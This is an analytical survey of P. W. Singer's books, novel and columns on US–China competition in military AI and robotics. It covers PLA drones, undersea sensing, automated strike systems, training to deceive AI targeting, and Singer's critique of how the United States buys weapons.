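# P. W. Singer on US–China competition in military AI and robotics

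## From Wired for War to Ghost Fleet: Singer's early warnings, 2009–2015

Peter Warren Singer is an American political scientist who writes about how new technology changes war, especially robots, artificial intelligence and the military rivalry between the United States and China. He is a strategist at New America, a Washington think tank, and teaches at Arizona State University. He previously ran a security research centre at the Brookings Institution. The biography on his website, P.W. Singer's *Full Site Text* (2026), lists advisory work for the US military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, as well as his work coordinating the defence policy task force of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. According to the biography, no author, living or dead, has more books on the US military's professional reading lists. Even if that is only roughly true, the military has recommended his books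 to many of its officers.

Singer's early warnings about China appear in two books. *Wired for War* (2009) is a nonfiction account of military robots. Singer and August Cole, a former defence-industry reporter for the Wall Street Journal, then wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war with China.

An unmanned system is an air, land or sea vehicle or weapon with no person aboard. A person may steer it remotely, or it may do part of the job on its own. Its autonomy is how much it does without a human command, from holding a course to choosing and attacking a target. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of China's Communist Party and includes a navy and an air force.

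### Robots, and who stays ahead in them

When Singer began *Wired for War*, robots were a slightly embarrassing subject for a defence scholar, and by his account no foundation would support the project. But the US military's use of robots was growing fast. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, counted 150 ground robots there by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. By then the US military also had 5,331 drones, almost double its number of manned fighter planes.

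Drawing on these figures, Singer calls robotics "the most important weapons development since the atomic bomb" in the book's opening note, then suggests that it may matter even more than the bomb. The machine gun and the atomic bomb let people shoot faster or destroy more, but robots do some of the fighting themselves, which ends what he calls humans' monopoly on war. He also worries that, because Americans no longer have a draft, war bonds or formal declarations of war, little will make their government hesitate to fight if machines also take the casualties.

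The reviewer for American Scientist disliked the "caffeinated, technology-hyping" manner of the book *Wired for War*, and the complaint has some merit. In a Carnegie Council talk of the same title, Singer (2009) said that computing power doubles every two years and that robots would therefore be a billion times more powerful within 25 years. He stressed that he meant this literally. But 25 years at that pace is twelve and a half doublings, which multiplies computing power by about 6,000. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, or sixty years. The rest of his case does not depend on the figure.

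In the same talk, Singer said there is "no such thing as a permanent first-mover advantage in technology". His examples were Wang computers, a once-common American brand, and the tank, which the British and French used first but the Germans used better. He counted 43 countries besides the United States working on military robots, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Iran, and asked what it means to fight with robot soldiers "whose hardware is increasingly made in China". He also thought the technology was unusually easy to copy because so much of it is commercial. He said a hobbyist could spend about $1,000 to build something much like the Raven, the small drone that American soldiers launched by hand in Iraq.

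As he put it, the claim is almost impossible to dispute, since hardly any lead is permanent. A planner needs to know how fast the lead goes and why, and one tank and one computer company can't settle that. Singer did offer a reason. A whole chapter of the book is about how the United States could lose what he calls the unmanned revolution, and he summed up its worry in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), for the blog of a Washington defence think tank. Americans, he said, have a "bigger is better" mentality. The Navy's planned combat drone was the size of a school bus and would cost $60–80 million in the most hopeful scenarios, so nobody would buy it in large numbers or risk losing it. If the future belonged instead to swarms of small, cheap, disposable machines from quick-moving firms, the leader of the revolution might end up its biggest loser. (The complaint later grew into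 a long campaign about the cost of American weapons.)

The best evidence for this is a story Singer tells in the laws-of-war essay. In 1979 the US Army began work on the Aquila, a small propeller drone that would circle over the front line and report what the enemy was doing. The Army then kept adding requirements for night vision, laser designators and the ability to survive ground fire, which made the drone heavier and easier to hit. The Army had planned to buy 780 aircraft for $560 million, but by 1987 it had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes. In the 1991 Gulf War the Navy flew the Pioneer, which it had bought secondhand from Israel and which was almost exactly like the drone the Army had wanted. This is a much better example than the tank because it has a date, a price and a cause unrelated to what engineers could build.

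Singer's warning about China's arrival in military robotics held up well. CNAS (2014) described a Chinese attack drone on public display, a test of a second, stealthier one, and a bomb-disposal robot similar to the American kind. It also cited a Pentagon advisory board's finding that every major manufacturer for the Chinese military had a research centre for unmanned systems. By 2016 China was a leading exporter of drones. Iraq bought its CH-4, a cheaper lookalike of the American Reaper, and used it against the Islamic State. Singer's count of countries with military robots rose from 43 to more than 50 in Brookings' *The Future of Weapons* (2012) and at least 80 by 2016, though he seems to have counted slightly different things each time. This evidence shows that other countries were taking up military robotics, but not that the United States was falling behind.

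For *The Drone Revolution Revisited*, Holland Michel and Gettinger (2016) of Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone had their students check the status of thirty systems that Singer had presented in *Wired for War* as early signs of a robotics revolution. Thirteen were active or in the field, three were still in development, and fourteen were defunct or dormant. The Marines had dropped BigDog, a four-legged robot pack animal, because it was too loud. The only Chinese machine in the survey, the CH-4, was one of six that the researchers added because Singer hadn't mentioned them in the book.

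Singer said his biggest surprise was the scale of American drone strikes outside openly declared wars. There had been more than 500 in Pakistan alone, compared with fewer than 50 when he was writing. He also put the US fleet at a little over 10,000 drones, nearly twice the 2008 number, and 12,000 ground robots. He had given the same number of ground robots seven years earlier, so that fleet had apparently stopped growing.

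### The war in the novel

Singer and Cole began *Ghost Fleet* in 2012. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) recall that most people in their field were then planning for more counterterrorism and believed that Washington could coax China into partnership. Singer and Cole did not believe this, and they cite history, Chinese military doctrine, Communist Party messaging and "our gut instincts" as their reasons.

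China's battle plan in the novel depends on Chinese-made hardware, which Singer had remarked on in 2009. A post-Communist, expansionist China, allied with Russia, faces a war-weary and declining United States. China ostensibly wants a rich bed of deep-sea minerals in nominally American waters. It attacks first in orbit, where US forces lose their GPS satellites, and then in cyberspace. Darby Stratford (2016), in *Intelligence in Public Media*, the review pages of the CIA's journal, describes the central tactic, in which the attackers activate malware already present in the semiconductor chips of American military hardware. Communications and weapons fail together. The F-35, the newest US stealth fighter, is useless because Chinese hackers take control of its microprocessors, most of which came from China. China can also find and sink American nuclear-missile submarines, which weakens the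 threat of nuclear retaliation. With US forces in the Pacific nearly blind, Chinese forces strike Pearl Harbor and occupy Hawaii.

The shared data and components that made the systems advanced also make them fail, because a flaw in one component affects them all on the same morning. The Navy's "ghost fleet" of retired warships predates this technology. As Small Wars Journal's *Ghost Fleet* (2015) explains, an enemy can't switch off chips that a ship doesn't have, and the crews signal to each other with lights, which electronic sensors don't detect. The old ships get help from American companies that 3D-print spare parts the supply chain can no longer deliver, from a swarm of drone fighters, and from an insurgency started by survivors in Hawaii. According to Military Times (2015), the insurgents make the occupation harder to sustain until the Chinese overreact and see that they cannot win,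 and the prewar borders are restored.

The novel has nearly 400 endnotes so that readers can trace a gadget or weakness in the story to a real programme or document, and a sceptical officer can't dismiss it all as science fiction. Brent Ziarnick reviewed the book for the Air Force's Strategic Studies Quarterly, under the title *Ghost Fleet*. He found it very strong on America's weakness in space and reliance on foreign chips, and gave a qualified yes on whether it enlightens readers about modern warfare.

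The notes support the parts of the plot individually, however, and can't establish whether the parts would all work together, as the plot requires. Suppose that blinding the satellites, triggering the chips, finding the missile submarines and surprising Hawaii each have a 70% chance of success, which is an invented number and probably a generous one. If they are independent, all four succeed about 24% of the time. They may not be independent, since defenders without satellites are easier to surprise, and that would improve the odds.

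### What came true, according to the authors

In the 2025 interview, Singer and Cole use the phrase "Ghost Fleet moments" for times when something from the book turns up in the news. They list closer military ties between China and Russia, the US Navy ending its railgun programme too early, and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire inserting himself into national security. They think planners used to gloss over cyber weapons, the vulnerable supply chain and increasingly autonomous drones, but that all three have become mainstream concerns. They point to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two China-led hacking campaigns, as signs that American networks are as exposed as ever.

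Singer and Cole also say that today they would add more about the wartime effects of information warfare and of political division inside America. Ghost Fleet gave these subjects only a few scenes: a port security guard films the first attack on a phone, and a movement of isolationist politicians, under foreign influence, is willing to accept defeat. They attribute this to a lack of room. It is a significant gap, because both subjects have since become a large part of discussions about conflict with China.

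Some of the hits are real, and betting on great-power rivalry in 2012 took some nerve when most of the field was thinking about insurgents. But the list is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Singer and Cole compiled it themselves from a novel with hundreds of details, and anyone who checks that many details over ten years will find some that match. The railgun item isn't even a clear prediction, because "too early" is an opinion about whether the gun was worth keeping. The interviewer also asked what hadn't developed as the novel anticipated, and Singer and Cole answered with things they had left out. They named nothing they had got wrong, although the novel depicts a China where Communist rule has ended, which has not happened.

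The tally of *Ghost Fleet*'s successes doesn't show how many checkable claims the book contains or how many failed. The Bard students made such a count for *Wired for War*, and the result was a sobering thirteen out of thirty. It would be hard to do the same for *Ghost Fleet*, which attaches no probabilities to its claims. Singer and his co-author, August Cole, also insisted in 2015 that the book was fiction and not prediction, which is a reasonable position but hard to hold while also keeping a tally of successes.

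The whole genre has the same problem. Ziarnick compares Singer to Hector Bywater, a naval writer who set out his views on the Pacific in a factual book in 1921, turned them into a novel in 1925, and correctly predicted much of the later war with Japan. People remember Bywater because of that war. Small Wars Journal's reviewer mentions Tom Clancy's *Debt of Honor*, a novel much like *Ghost Fleet*, in which the United States fights Japan again. That war never came, but the novel, published seven years before September 11, ends with a pilot crashing an airliner into the Capitol.

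Garretson, an Air Force officer, offered a more modest defence of *Ghost Fleet*, calling the novel "a wonderful inoculation against surprise". It can serve that purpose without coming true, as long as it makes planners ask where the chips come from.

### The missing reasons for war, and two hostile readings

In *Ghost Fleet*, a review for The Diplomat, the political scientist Robert Farley objects that Singer and Cole rush to the action and skip the reasons for the war. He thinks they write as if the international system made the war inevitable and the details incidental. But a state's reasons for fighting shape what it tries to seize, how far it will escalate, how much of its society it mobilizes and when it will stop. Ziarnick calls the motive for the war "mechanical", and Stratford also wanted an account of how relations between the three powers got so bad. The Lowy Institute's reviewer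 disagreed in *Book Review* (2015) and thought the book did "an able job" of explaining the war through nuclear terrorism, competition for resources, financial crisis and technological change.

Singer and Cole don't address this objection in the interview. It doesn't undermine the novel's warning about chips and satellites, which are weak points whatever Beijing's motives might be. But it does make *Ghost Fleet* nearly useless for judging whether China would attack. A government that would gamble everything on a mineral field is a very different opponent from one that fears losing Taiwan, say, and readers learn little from the novel about which one the United States faces.

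Singer and Cole also answer two other critics, both unnamed. A Chinese officer, reviewing *Ghost Fleet* for one of the PLA's colleges, wrote that they wanted to justify an American build-up in order to start a war with China. They reply that this can't be the message, because the war in the book neither starts nor ends well for the United States. That addresses the charge that they wanted a war, but the charge about the build-up is harder to rebut, because a story in which America loses Hawaii through faults in its forces is partly an argument for spending money on those forces.

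The other critic, a military professor in the United States, took Singer and Cole for techno-optimists who wanted to prove that technology decides wars and neglected the human side. They say they were trying to show the opposite, that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. The plot mostly supports them, and so does Singer's record. In 2009 he was already mocking the 1990s theory that computer networks would "lift the fog of war", and in 2025 he and Cole make the same complaint about enthusiasts for military AI. Still, if the professor misread the book, the mistake is understandable, since Ziarnick expected readers to finish the novel remembering some interesting technology but not one character's name.

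### Useful fiction as a business

Singer and Cole use stories based on documented research to inform planners, a method they call useful fiction, or FICINT, short for fictional intelligence. In 2021 they started a company, also called Useful Fiction, to sell it. Clients worried about the future commission short stories, graphic novellas, wargame scenarios or workshops. The company argues in its *Full Content for LLMs* that leaders pay more attention to a gripping story than to "a plodding report", and that people who have read the same story then share a vocabulary. It says it wants to change how its clients behave as well as inform them.

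By 2025 the company had worked with more than 60 partners, including every US military service, NATO members and large corporations. One product is *Task Force Talon*, a book-length story for the US Army about a young officer defending an allied country, which includes lessons from the Army's field manual. Singer and Cole say that their stories have helped win approval for "literally billion-dollar investments" that would otherwise have failed, and the company's site credits *Ghost Fleet* with influencing decisions on procurement and doctrine. These claims may well be true, but the people making them are selling the service and don't say which investments or decisions they mean. The novel's place on the reading lists of the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps is easier to verify. It shows that military leaders wanted officers to read the book, but not that anyone bought a different ship or checked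 a chip because of it.

The company's clients also put it in an awkward position, because they include armed forces whose blind spots it dramatizes and some of the big contractors that would sell those forces the remedy. Writers commissioned to imagine a future war will rarely conclude that the customer should do less.

In February 2026 the news site Defense One (2026) gave the two men a regular column for such stories, called "Fictional Intelligence". Singer had just finished writing a nonfiction column there about the PLA, called "China Intelligence".

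## What Singer reports about China's military AI and robots, 2016–2026

After the novel *Ghost Fleet*, Singer kept writing about Chinese weapons, but in nonfiction. He and Jeffrey Lin covered them in "Eastern Arsenal", a series for the magazine *Popular Science*. *China's Technology and Military*, a selection of articles on Singer's website, includes one piece from the magazine, a September 2016 article on China's ambitions in space.

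In June 2017 Singer told Wired that a bill to limit Chinese investment in American AI wouldn't stop China, a superpower with the world's second-largest economy and a government that had made AI a priority. He contrasted AI with stealth, a technology the United States had and the Soviet Union didn't. New America reprinted the remark in *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017). Singer was right, but a policy that doesn't stop a rival can still slow it down. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that in 2023 and 2024 the PLA sought chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, so Washington has something to withhold as long as the PLA wants those chips.

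### A column built from open sources

Most of Singer's recent writing on the PLA appeared in his Defense One column, "The China Intelligence". His most frequent co-author is Tye Graham, whom Defense One describes as a senior researcher at the firm BluePath Labs and a retired US Army Foreign Area Officer, meaning a regional specialist. John S. Van Oudenaren, also of BluePath, and Josh Baughman, of the US Air Force's Air University, wrote others with him. The subjects run from exoskeletons and reusable rockets to what Singer calls "full-stack" defence-innovation cities. (His own list dates the article on cities to January 2025, probably a slip for 2026, since he places it above pieces from December 2025.)

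The column relies on public Chinese sources. CND Salisbury's copy of one article, *Undersea sensor net to turn the ocean transparent* (2025), still has links to journal papers, patents, a Qingdao newspaper and local government websites. Other articles use PLA Daily (the military's official newspaper), company catalogues or, in one case, a video playing in a sales booth.

Such material is good evidence of what the PLA wants and what its officers worry about, but not of what works. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, an earlier CSET study, warned that even PLA authors may not know about the newest systems or may lack permission to discuss them, and that censors may remove unwelcome articles. Open sources can therefore omit real weapons as well as describe imaginary ones. A company selling a weapon has plenty of reason to mislead readers, but Bresnick thought that experts writing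 in Chinese for other experts had little.

It therefore matters whether PLA units use a system, whether they have only tried it in an exercise, or whether only its maker or a newspaper has described it working. Singer and his co-authors usually give enough detail for a careful reader to tell which is the case, but their opening paragraphs tend not to distinguish the three.

### Drones and supplies already in use

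Singer's best-supported reporting is on drones. In Defense One's *China's burgeoning drone arsenal shows power of civil-military fusion* (2025), Van Oudenaren and Singer list five joint exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and April 2025 in which the PLA flew drones. All the PLA's services and regional commands now use them, for tasks including border patrol, jamming, anti-submarine warfare and strikes. Observers have spotted the TB-001 attack drone near Japanese airspace several times, and Van Oudenaren and Singer infer that it is probably in service with the command responsible for Taiwan.

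They credit military-civil fusion, China's policy of having the armed forces and civilian industry and research serve each other. State companies build most of the aircraft, including the Wing Loong and Caihong series, which China also exports. Universities do much of the research. Beihang University carried out China's first successful drone test in 1959 and now has agreements with several of the state arms companies. Private firms mostly make parts, but one of them, Sichuan Tengden, builds the TB-001. It is not entirely separate from the state sector, since its founder used to be a senior official at AVIC, the state company that makes the Wing Loong.

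China made more than a quarter of the world's military drone sales between 2018 and mid-2024, though that figure doesn't measure what the PLA itself owns. Van Oudenaren and Singer predict that in a war over Taiwan China would probably use drones "on a scale unseen in human history". China's civilian factories make the numbers plausible, but a camera drone needs a warhead, a radio that survives jamming and a trained operator before it is much use in a war. They also report that the PLA is still working out which kinds of drone it needs. Meanwhile, it keeps buying crewed fighters and large warships in quantity.

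There is better evidence of demand for defences against drones. Singer and Graham (2025), in *China's Counter-UAV Efforts Reveal More than Technological Advancement*, counted more than 3,000 Chinese manufacturers of anti-drone equipment and 205 government procurement notices for it in 2024. The notices are stronger evidence of demand than the number of manufacturers, because a manufacturer may not have any customers yet.

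It is harder to say how much of this is AI. Two PLA researchers cited by Van Oudenaren and Singer describe a shift from several people controlling one drone to one person controlling many. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised some 200 drones, according to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The test supports their account of the shift, but drones need far less autonomy to fly a rehearsed pattern than to look for targets under fire.

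The PLA also has logistics equipment in daily use, though supplies get less attention than attack drones. Defense One's *Inside China's nascent, AI-powered military logistics system* (2025), which New America lists under Singer's name, divides the logistics plan into three layers. Sensors and item codes track what each unit has and needs, AI matches the orders to warehouses and transport, and robots carry the goods over the last stretch.

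The first layer largely exists. By late 2024, prototype shared warehouses held over 100,000 items and had made nearly 80,000 loans, so units did not have to haul a whole camp to every exercise. Networked sensors report fuel levels at depots. The second layer is less developed. Its main working example is an app through which troops in Tibet order supplies, and a central platform combines the orders and plans deliveries. Civilians have had the same kind of service for years. For the third layer, the PLA has practised resupply with cargo drones in the mountains and on the coast, and has displayed a tracked robot carrier called the Mule-200.

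So the part in regular use is mostly barcodes and databases, and much of the AI is still to come. *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets*, a commentary in The Strategist for an Australian defence think tank, objects that the prediction models weren't designed for wrecked roads, cut communications and sudden jumps in consumption. Singer makes the related point that the data hubs that make the system efficient in peacetime would be obvious targets in a war.

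### The undersea network

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. PLA theorists worry that the whole chain fails if an enemy destroys one link. They want a kill web instead, which joins many sensors and weapons so that information can take another route. In *Indo-Pacific security*, a reprint of their October column, Graham and Singer (2025) describe how China hopes to build a kill web across the western Pacific to find American submarines.

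The plan, called Transparent Ocean, has five layers. Satellites scan wide areas and alert the sensors below. Buoys and robot vessels at the surface convert slow underwater sound signals into satellite or mobile-phone signals. Gliders and underwater drones patrol for weeks between the surface and the seabed. On the seabed, cabled stations listen for submarines and recharge the drones so they don't have to surface. The last layer, the "Deep Blue Brain", combines all the data and passes targets to weapons. In one study from the Dalian Naval Academy, a model identified 45 alternative routes from sensor to weapon and ranked them by striking power and speed.

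An example with invented numbers shows why this appeals to planners. Suppose a strike needs a sensor, a relay, a data centre and a weapon, and each has an 80% chance of surviving. A single chain then works about 41% of the time. With three completely separate chains, the chance that at least one works is 79%. If all three share a data centre, that chance falls to 71%, and adding sensors can never raise it above 80%, because every chain fails if the data centre is lost. In Transparent Ocean, the Brain could well be a shared component of this kind.

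Parts of the network exist. In 2014 a Zhejiang University observatory linked seabed probes to shore and received their data in real time. *Exploring China's Unmanned Ocean Network*, from AMTI, a Washington project that tracks Asian maritime disputes, identified floating sensor stations between Hainan and the Paracel Islands, and another that China put on Bombay Reef in 2018. The evidence from exercises is weaker. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian ships hunted submarines together near Vladivostok and shared their tracks in real time. Graham and Singer call this an early demonstration of a "mature, automated kill web". That overstates the evidence, since two navies can share tracks over an ordinary data link.

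The political scientist Michael Horowitz cited Graham and Singer's article when he testified to a US congressional commission in February 2026. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) concluded that the sensor network was still in research and prototyping and had not yet been deployed. He also thought a transparent ocean was unlikely because communicating underwater is so hard. China's large underwater drones impressed him more. China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea, while the largest American one, the Orca, is 26 metres. Horowitz warned that nobody outside China knows whether the drones perform as well as their specifications suggest. Graham and Singer treat such vehicles mainly as test beds and support for the sensor network, but the drones may matter sooner than the network.

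### Automated strikes, and how to fool them

In *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, published in Defense One in March 2025, Graham and Singer describe a land-based AI system called the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state arms company Norinco. The system sends out drones and uses their live data to model the battlefield and track targets. It then draws up a strike plan, distributes the firing information and carries out follow-up strikes. According to a video at Norinco's booth at the November 2024 Zhuhai air show, the system does almost all of this by itself, and people give only the commands to fire.

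The PLA used the system in an exercise, but the claim about how autonomous it is comes from Norinco. Graham and Singer don't report its hit rate, how many units have it, or how it performs under jamming, which would probably be its first problem because it depends on data from drones. The human role is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an officer who has seen only the targets and plan the system produced has little basis for refusing to fire.

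Other claims in the article have less evidence behind them. Chinese military analysts say that Norinco's AI-equipped brigades are better digitized than American ones. A Chinese consultancy says that the firm U-Tenet, which makes a planning tool called Tianji, has a database of over a million military documents. The article cites no test of either claim, though Graham and Singer say at the end that everything depends on whether the PLA can make these tools work in realistic conditions.

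They had argued in Defense One in February 2025 that Beijing saw the Chinese language model DeepSeek as a breakthrough for its strategic independence. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests to deploy DeepSeek's models, and a Reuters investigation in BusinessWorld describes a Norinco vehicle, the P60, that uses DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. But Probasco and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained its models on American hardware, so the independence is incomplete.

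Chinese officers expect their opponents to have such systems too, and train to deceive those systems. In Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), Graham and Singer describe a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, seemed to destroy the Red side's artillery, but it had fired at decoy guns and fake unit signatures, and its shots gave away its positions. By the time the controllers stopped the exercise, Blue had lost more than half its fire units.

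PLA Daily set out the theory in May 2025, which calls for attacking the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at once. Troops can corrupt the data, for instance with coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another. They can exploit weaknesses in the algorithms with inputs that confuse the model. They can attack computing power by striking data centres or by flooding sensors with so much noise that the computers can't keep up. PLA writers also want commanders to practise overruling their own AI, and training scenarios now include bad AI advice for them to catch.

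This is among the best-supported articles in the column, because the PLA has been running such drills since at least August 2023, when an air force drone regiment made its pilots sort real targets from fake ones. The Zhurihe result is hard to interpret, though, because decoys fooled gunners long before AI, and the story doesn't show how much of Blue's mistake was due to software. Blue was also a Chinese unit, so if its AI did pick the wrong targets, the exercise is as much evidence of a weakness in Chinese AI as of Chinese troops' skill at deceiving it.

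The article's list of products is weaker evidence. Inflatable radar vehicles and camouflage nets clearly fit the theory, but Tencent's tools for protecting language models against malicious prompts are defensive software. Graham and Singer only infer that the PLA also learns from these tools how to attack.

### Humanoid robots

The column describes hopes for humanoid robots but hardly any military equipment. Defense One's *China's military aims to harness the coming 'ChatGPT for robotics'* (2025), by Baughman and Singer, opens with a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025. Tiangong Ultra, the fastest of 21 robots, finished in 2 hours 40 minutes, at about 8 kilometres per hour, while the human winner took just over an hour.

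The "ChatGPT" of the title comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that a ChatGPT moment for general robotics was near. The idea is that a robot could learn general skills the way a language model learns general language. One kind of model turns camera images and readings from the robot's joints into movement, so the robot can pick up an object it never trained on. Another method generates variations on movements people have taught the robot. Once one robot has a new skill, others can download it.

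PLA writers like humanoid robots because they can use tools, buildings and weapons made for people. They also imagine deploying the robots in large groups and using them to draw fire, and one author envisions them in street fighting during an invasion of Taiwan. Other PLA writers worry that a robot might lack common sense, or that hackers might turn it against its own side. Baughman and Singer report these doubts at length, and they name no humanoid in a PLA unit or military exercise. China's lead in manufacturing humanoids is better established than their military use. Morgan Stanley estimates that China has 63% of the global supply chain for them.

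### How far along the PLA is

Chinese experts used to be more pessimistic about China's military AI than Singer is in his column. Bresnick read 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI, and most of the experts who wrote them thought the United States was ahead. Some PLA data was still on paper. China hadn't fought a war in over four decades, so it had little combat data for training AI, and its exercises were a poor substitute. The experts also complained about sensors, communications and unexplainable software. The articles predate the recent boom in language models, so they are more useful as history than as a description of the PLA now, although better models don't make up for the lack of combat data.

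By 2023, PLA writers were more excited about AI. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, surveyed about 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory, 132 of which discussed AI. He found that the writers knew the dangers well, including runaway weapons and accidental escalation. They were betting on AI anyway because they expected it to create new forms of war in which the old problems might disappear. One article took AI's high scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad as a sign that it might soon surpass most commanders. Takagi compares this with the 1920s theorists who thought bombers alone could win wars. His finding also points to a risk in Singer's method, since a column that draws heavily on PLA Daily can pass the newspaper's overconfidence on to American readers.

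The 2026 evidence is mixed. Defense News quotes Sophie Wushuang Yi, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as saying that Chinese academics admit in their papers that China can't yet close the overall gap with the United States in military AI. A Taiwan-based analyst told the same outlet that China may already be ahead in AI for drone swarms, which could be true even if China trails overall.

The PLA's own procurement requests are the best check on Singer. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024 and read a large subset closely. The PLA asked for software to combine data from different sensors, recognize submarines by sonar, see through camouflage, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most of the requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver,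 which suggests the PLA was experimenting. None of the requests was for a major weapon, and they can't show whether the PLA adopted anything the suppliers delivered.

The PLA's requests strongly support Singer's broadest claim, that China is working on AI for all kinds of military uses and looking to civilian companies for help. They are independent of his evidence in an important respect, because an army asking for a tool isn't trying to sell one. They also fit his account of what the PLA wants, especially underwater. But if the PLA is still asking for submarine-recognition software, it probably doesn't have a working version it is satisfied with. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the young firms that military-civil fusion is supposed to bring in.

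The evidence also supports Singer's claim that the PLA learns quickly from the war in Ukraine. In Defense One (2024), he and Graham linked the war to the PLA's reorganization that April, which created a separate force for information networks. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, a study for the think tank CSIS, Lee and Bondar (2026) describe how China has applied lessons from the drone war to training, procurement, hardware and unit structure. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's effort the most systematic of any outside power, though limited because China isn't fighting in the war.

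The evidence doesn't support a general Chinese lead, and Singer mostly stops short of claiming one. Large underwater drones are the clearest exception, and swarms may be another. Singer is least reliable when he describes a plan as if it were nearly a capability, as he does with the kill web. Some of the remaining obstacles aren't technical. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that in November 2026 PLA Daily writers complained that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers make drone warfare decisions themselves.

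## Singer's case against the way the United States buys weapons, 2015–2026

On 3 November 2015, Singer told the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose members approve military spending, that they were buying the wrong weapons. *Ghost Fleet*, a novel in which advanced weapons fail in a war with China, had come out four months earlier. The transcript, *Senate Hearing 114-211*, contains his remarks and a longer written statement.

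### What Singer wanted to change

Singer told the senators that American planners since 1945 had counted on being a generation ahead in technology. He thought they no longer could, because rivals were stealing designs, China's research spending was catching up, and anyone could buy very good equipment off the shelf. Most of the Pentagon's top ten programmes had been conceived at least 18 years earlier, and a few before Singer was born.

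Singer called the results "the Pontiac Azteks of war", after a 2001 car designed to be a sports car, a minivan and an SUV. His examples were jet fighters with a shorter range than their Second World War equivalents, a tanker aircraft without the defences for anything above a "medium threat", and a warship that the Navy's own tester didn't expect to survive intense combat.

Singer wanted the Pentagon to stop ordering weapons in bulk before testing them properly. He also wanted networks of small, cheap satellites instead of a few billion-dollar ones, and big experimental exercises like those of the 1920s and 1930s. Above all, he wanted the Pentagon to get rid of what was outdated. Promising projects fail in what the Pentagon calls the "valley of death", between the laboratory and a regular budget, because an older weapon, a factory or a branch of the service is in the way. Singer had used the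 tank as an example in 2009, and he now explained how the British lost their lead in it. After brilliant trials, they held back because tank warfare would have upset their regimental system.

Singer diagnosed the problem well but offered little in the way of a plan to fix it. He didn't name a programme to cancel, even when the chairman, John McCain, asked him about the F-35. He suggested that the plane might be like the Gloster Gladiator, an excellent biplane that was out of date before it left development, and then said that the United States would buy it anyway. Another witness, Clark, more practically suggested that the Pentagon keep its slow process for ships and manned aircraft, which have to last for decades, and use a fast one for everything else, writing the requirements while engineers test a prototype.

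In *We have China's 'anti-access' challenge exactly backward* (Defense One, 2023), Singer argued that the United States and its partners should make their own waters and skies too dangerous to attack, and do it cheaply enough that China has the cost problem. American analysts worry about how to break through China's "anti-access, area denial" forces, the weapons that would keep American forces away from its coast, but Singer pointed out that neither the United States nor its partners want any Chinese territory.

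Singer proposed shared monitoring of the region's air and sea, using large numbers of cheap drones that any partner could connect to, and closer military ties like those with Japan. He also wanted weapons that poorer partners could afford, such as mobile air defences, coastal anti-ship missiles and sea mines. He wrote that mines have sunk more warships in the past 50 years than any other weapon, yet get little money or attention. He admitted that selling allies expensive jets instead brings profits and lowers the price for American forces.

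Singer's argument is weakest on Taiwan. American ships and aircraft defending the island would have to operate within range of Chinese missiles even if they never reached the Chinese mainland, so the Pentagon can't set aside the problem that Singer wants to reverse.

Singer wrote *For 250 years, it's been 'change or lose' for our military* (Defense One, 2025) with Robert Neller, a retired general who had led the Marine Corps. The military calls a drone "attritable" if losing the drone is acceptable. Singer and Neller said drones must also be affordable, because the United States was orders of magnitude behind the four million that Ukraine would build, buy and use that year. Most of their proposals were about people. They wanted repair crews near the front, the brightest recruits in combat jobs, data scientists serving with units the way chaplains and lawyers do, and every general and every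 private to understand AI and robots. They didn't say what the military should give up to pay for these changes, though Singer had called that choice the heart of the problem in 2015.

### The awful arithmetic

On 2 December 2025 Singer put the complaint into numbers in Defense One's *The awful arithmetic of our wars*, whose title borrows a phrase from Abraham Lincoln. The main idea is cost imposition, making an opponent spend far more to respond than you spend to act. Singer's model is the Cold War, when American programmes such as stealth and the Star Wars missile shield persuaded the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that his country couldn't keep up. This is an odd model for the article because both programmes were extremely expensive. If they worked as cost imposition, it was because the United States was much richer than the Soviet Union, whereas Singer expects China's economy to be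 the world's largest soon.

Singer's newer examples fit his argument better. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine used drones that reportedly cost less than $500 each to damage Russian bombers worth many millions. By contrast, Operation Midnight Hammer, the 2025 US strike on Iran's nuclear sites, cost $196 million by one estimate, which covers the B-2 bombers' flying hours and the Tomahawk missiles. Singer accepts that the strike may have been worth the cost. He is more critical of the US campaign that spring against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Pentagon spent roughly $5 billion on it, and the attacks had resumed by December.

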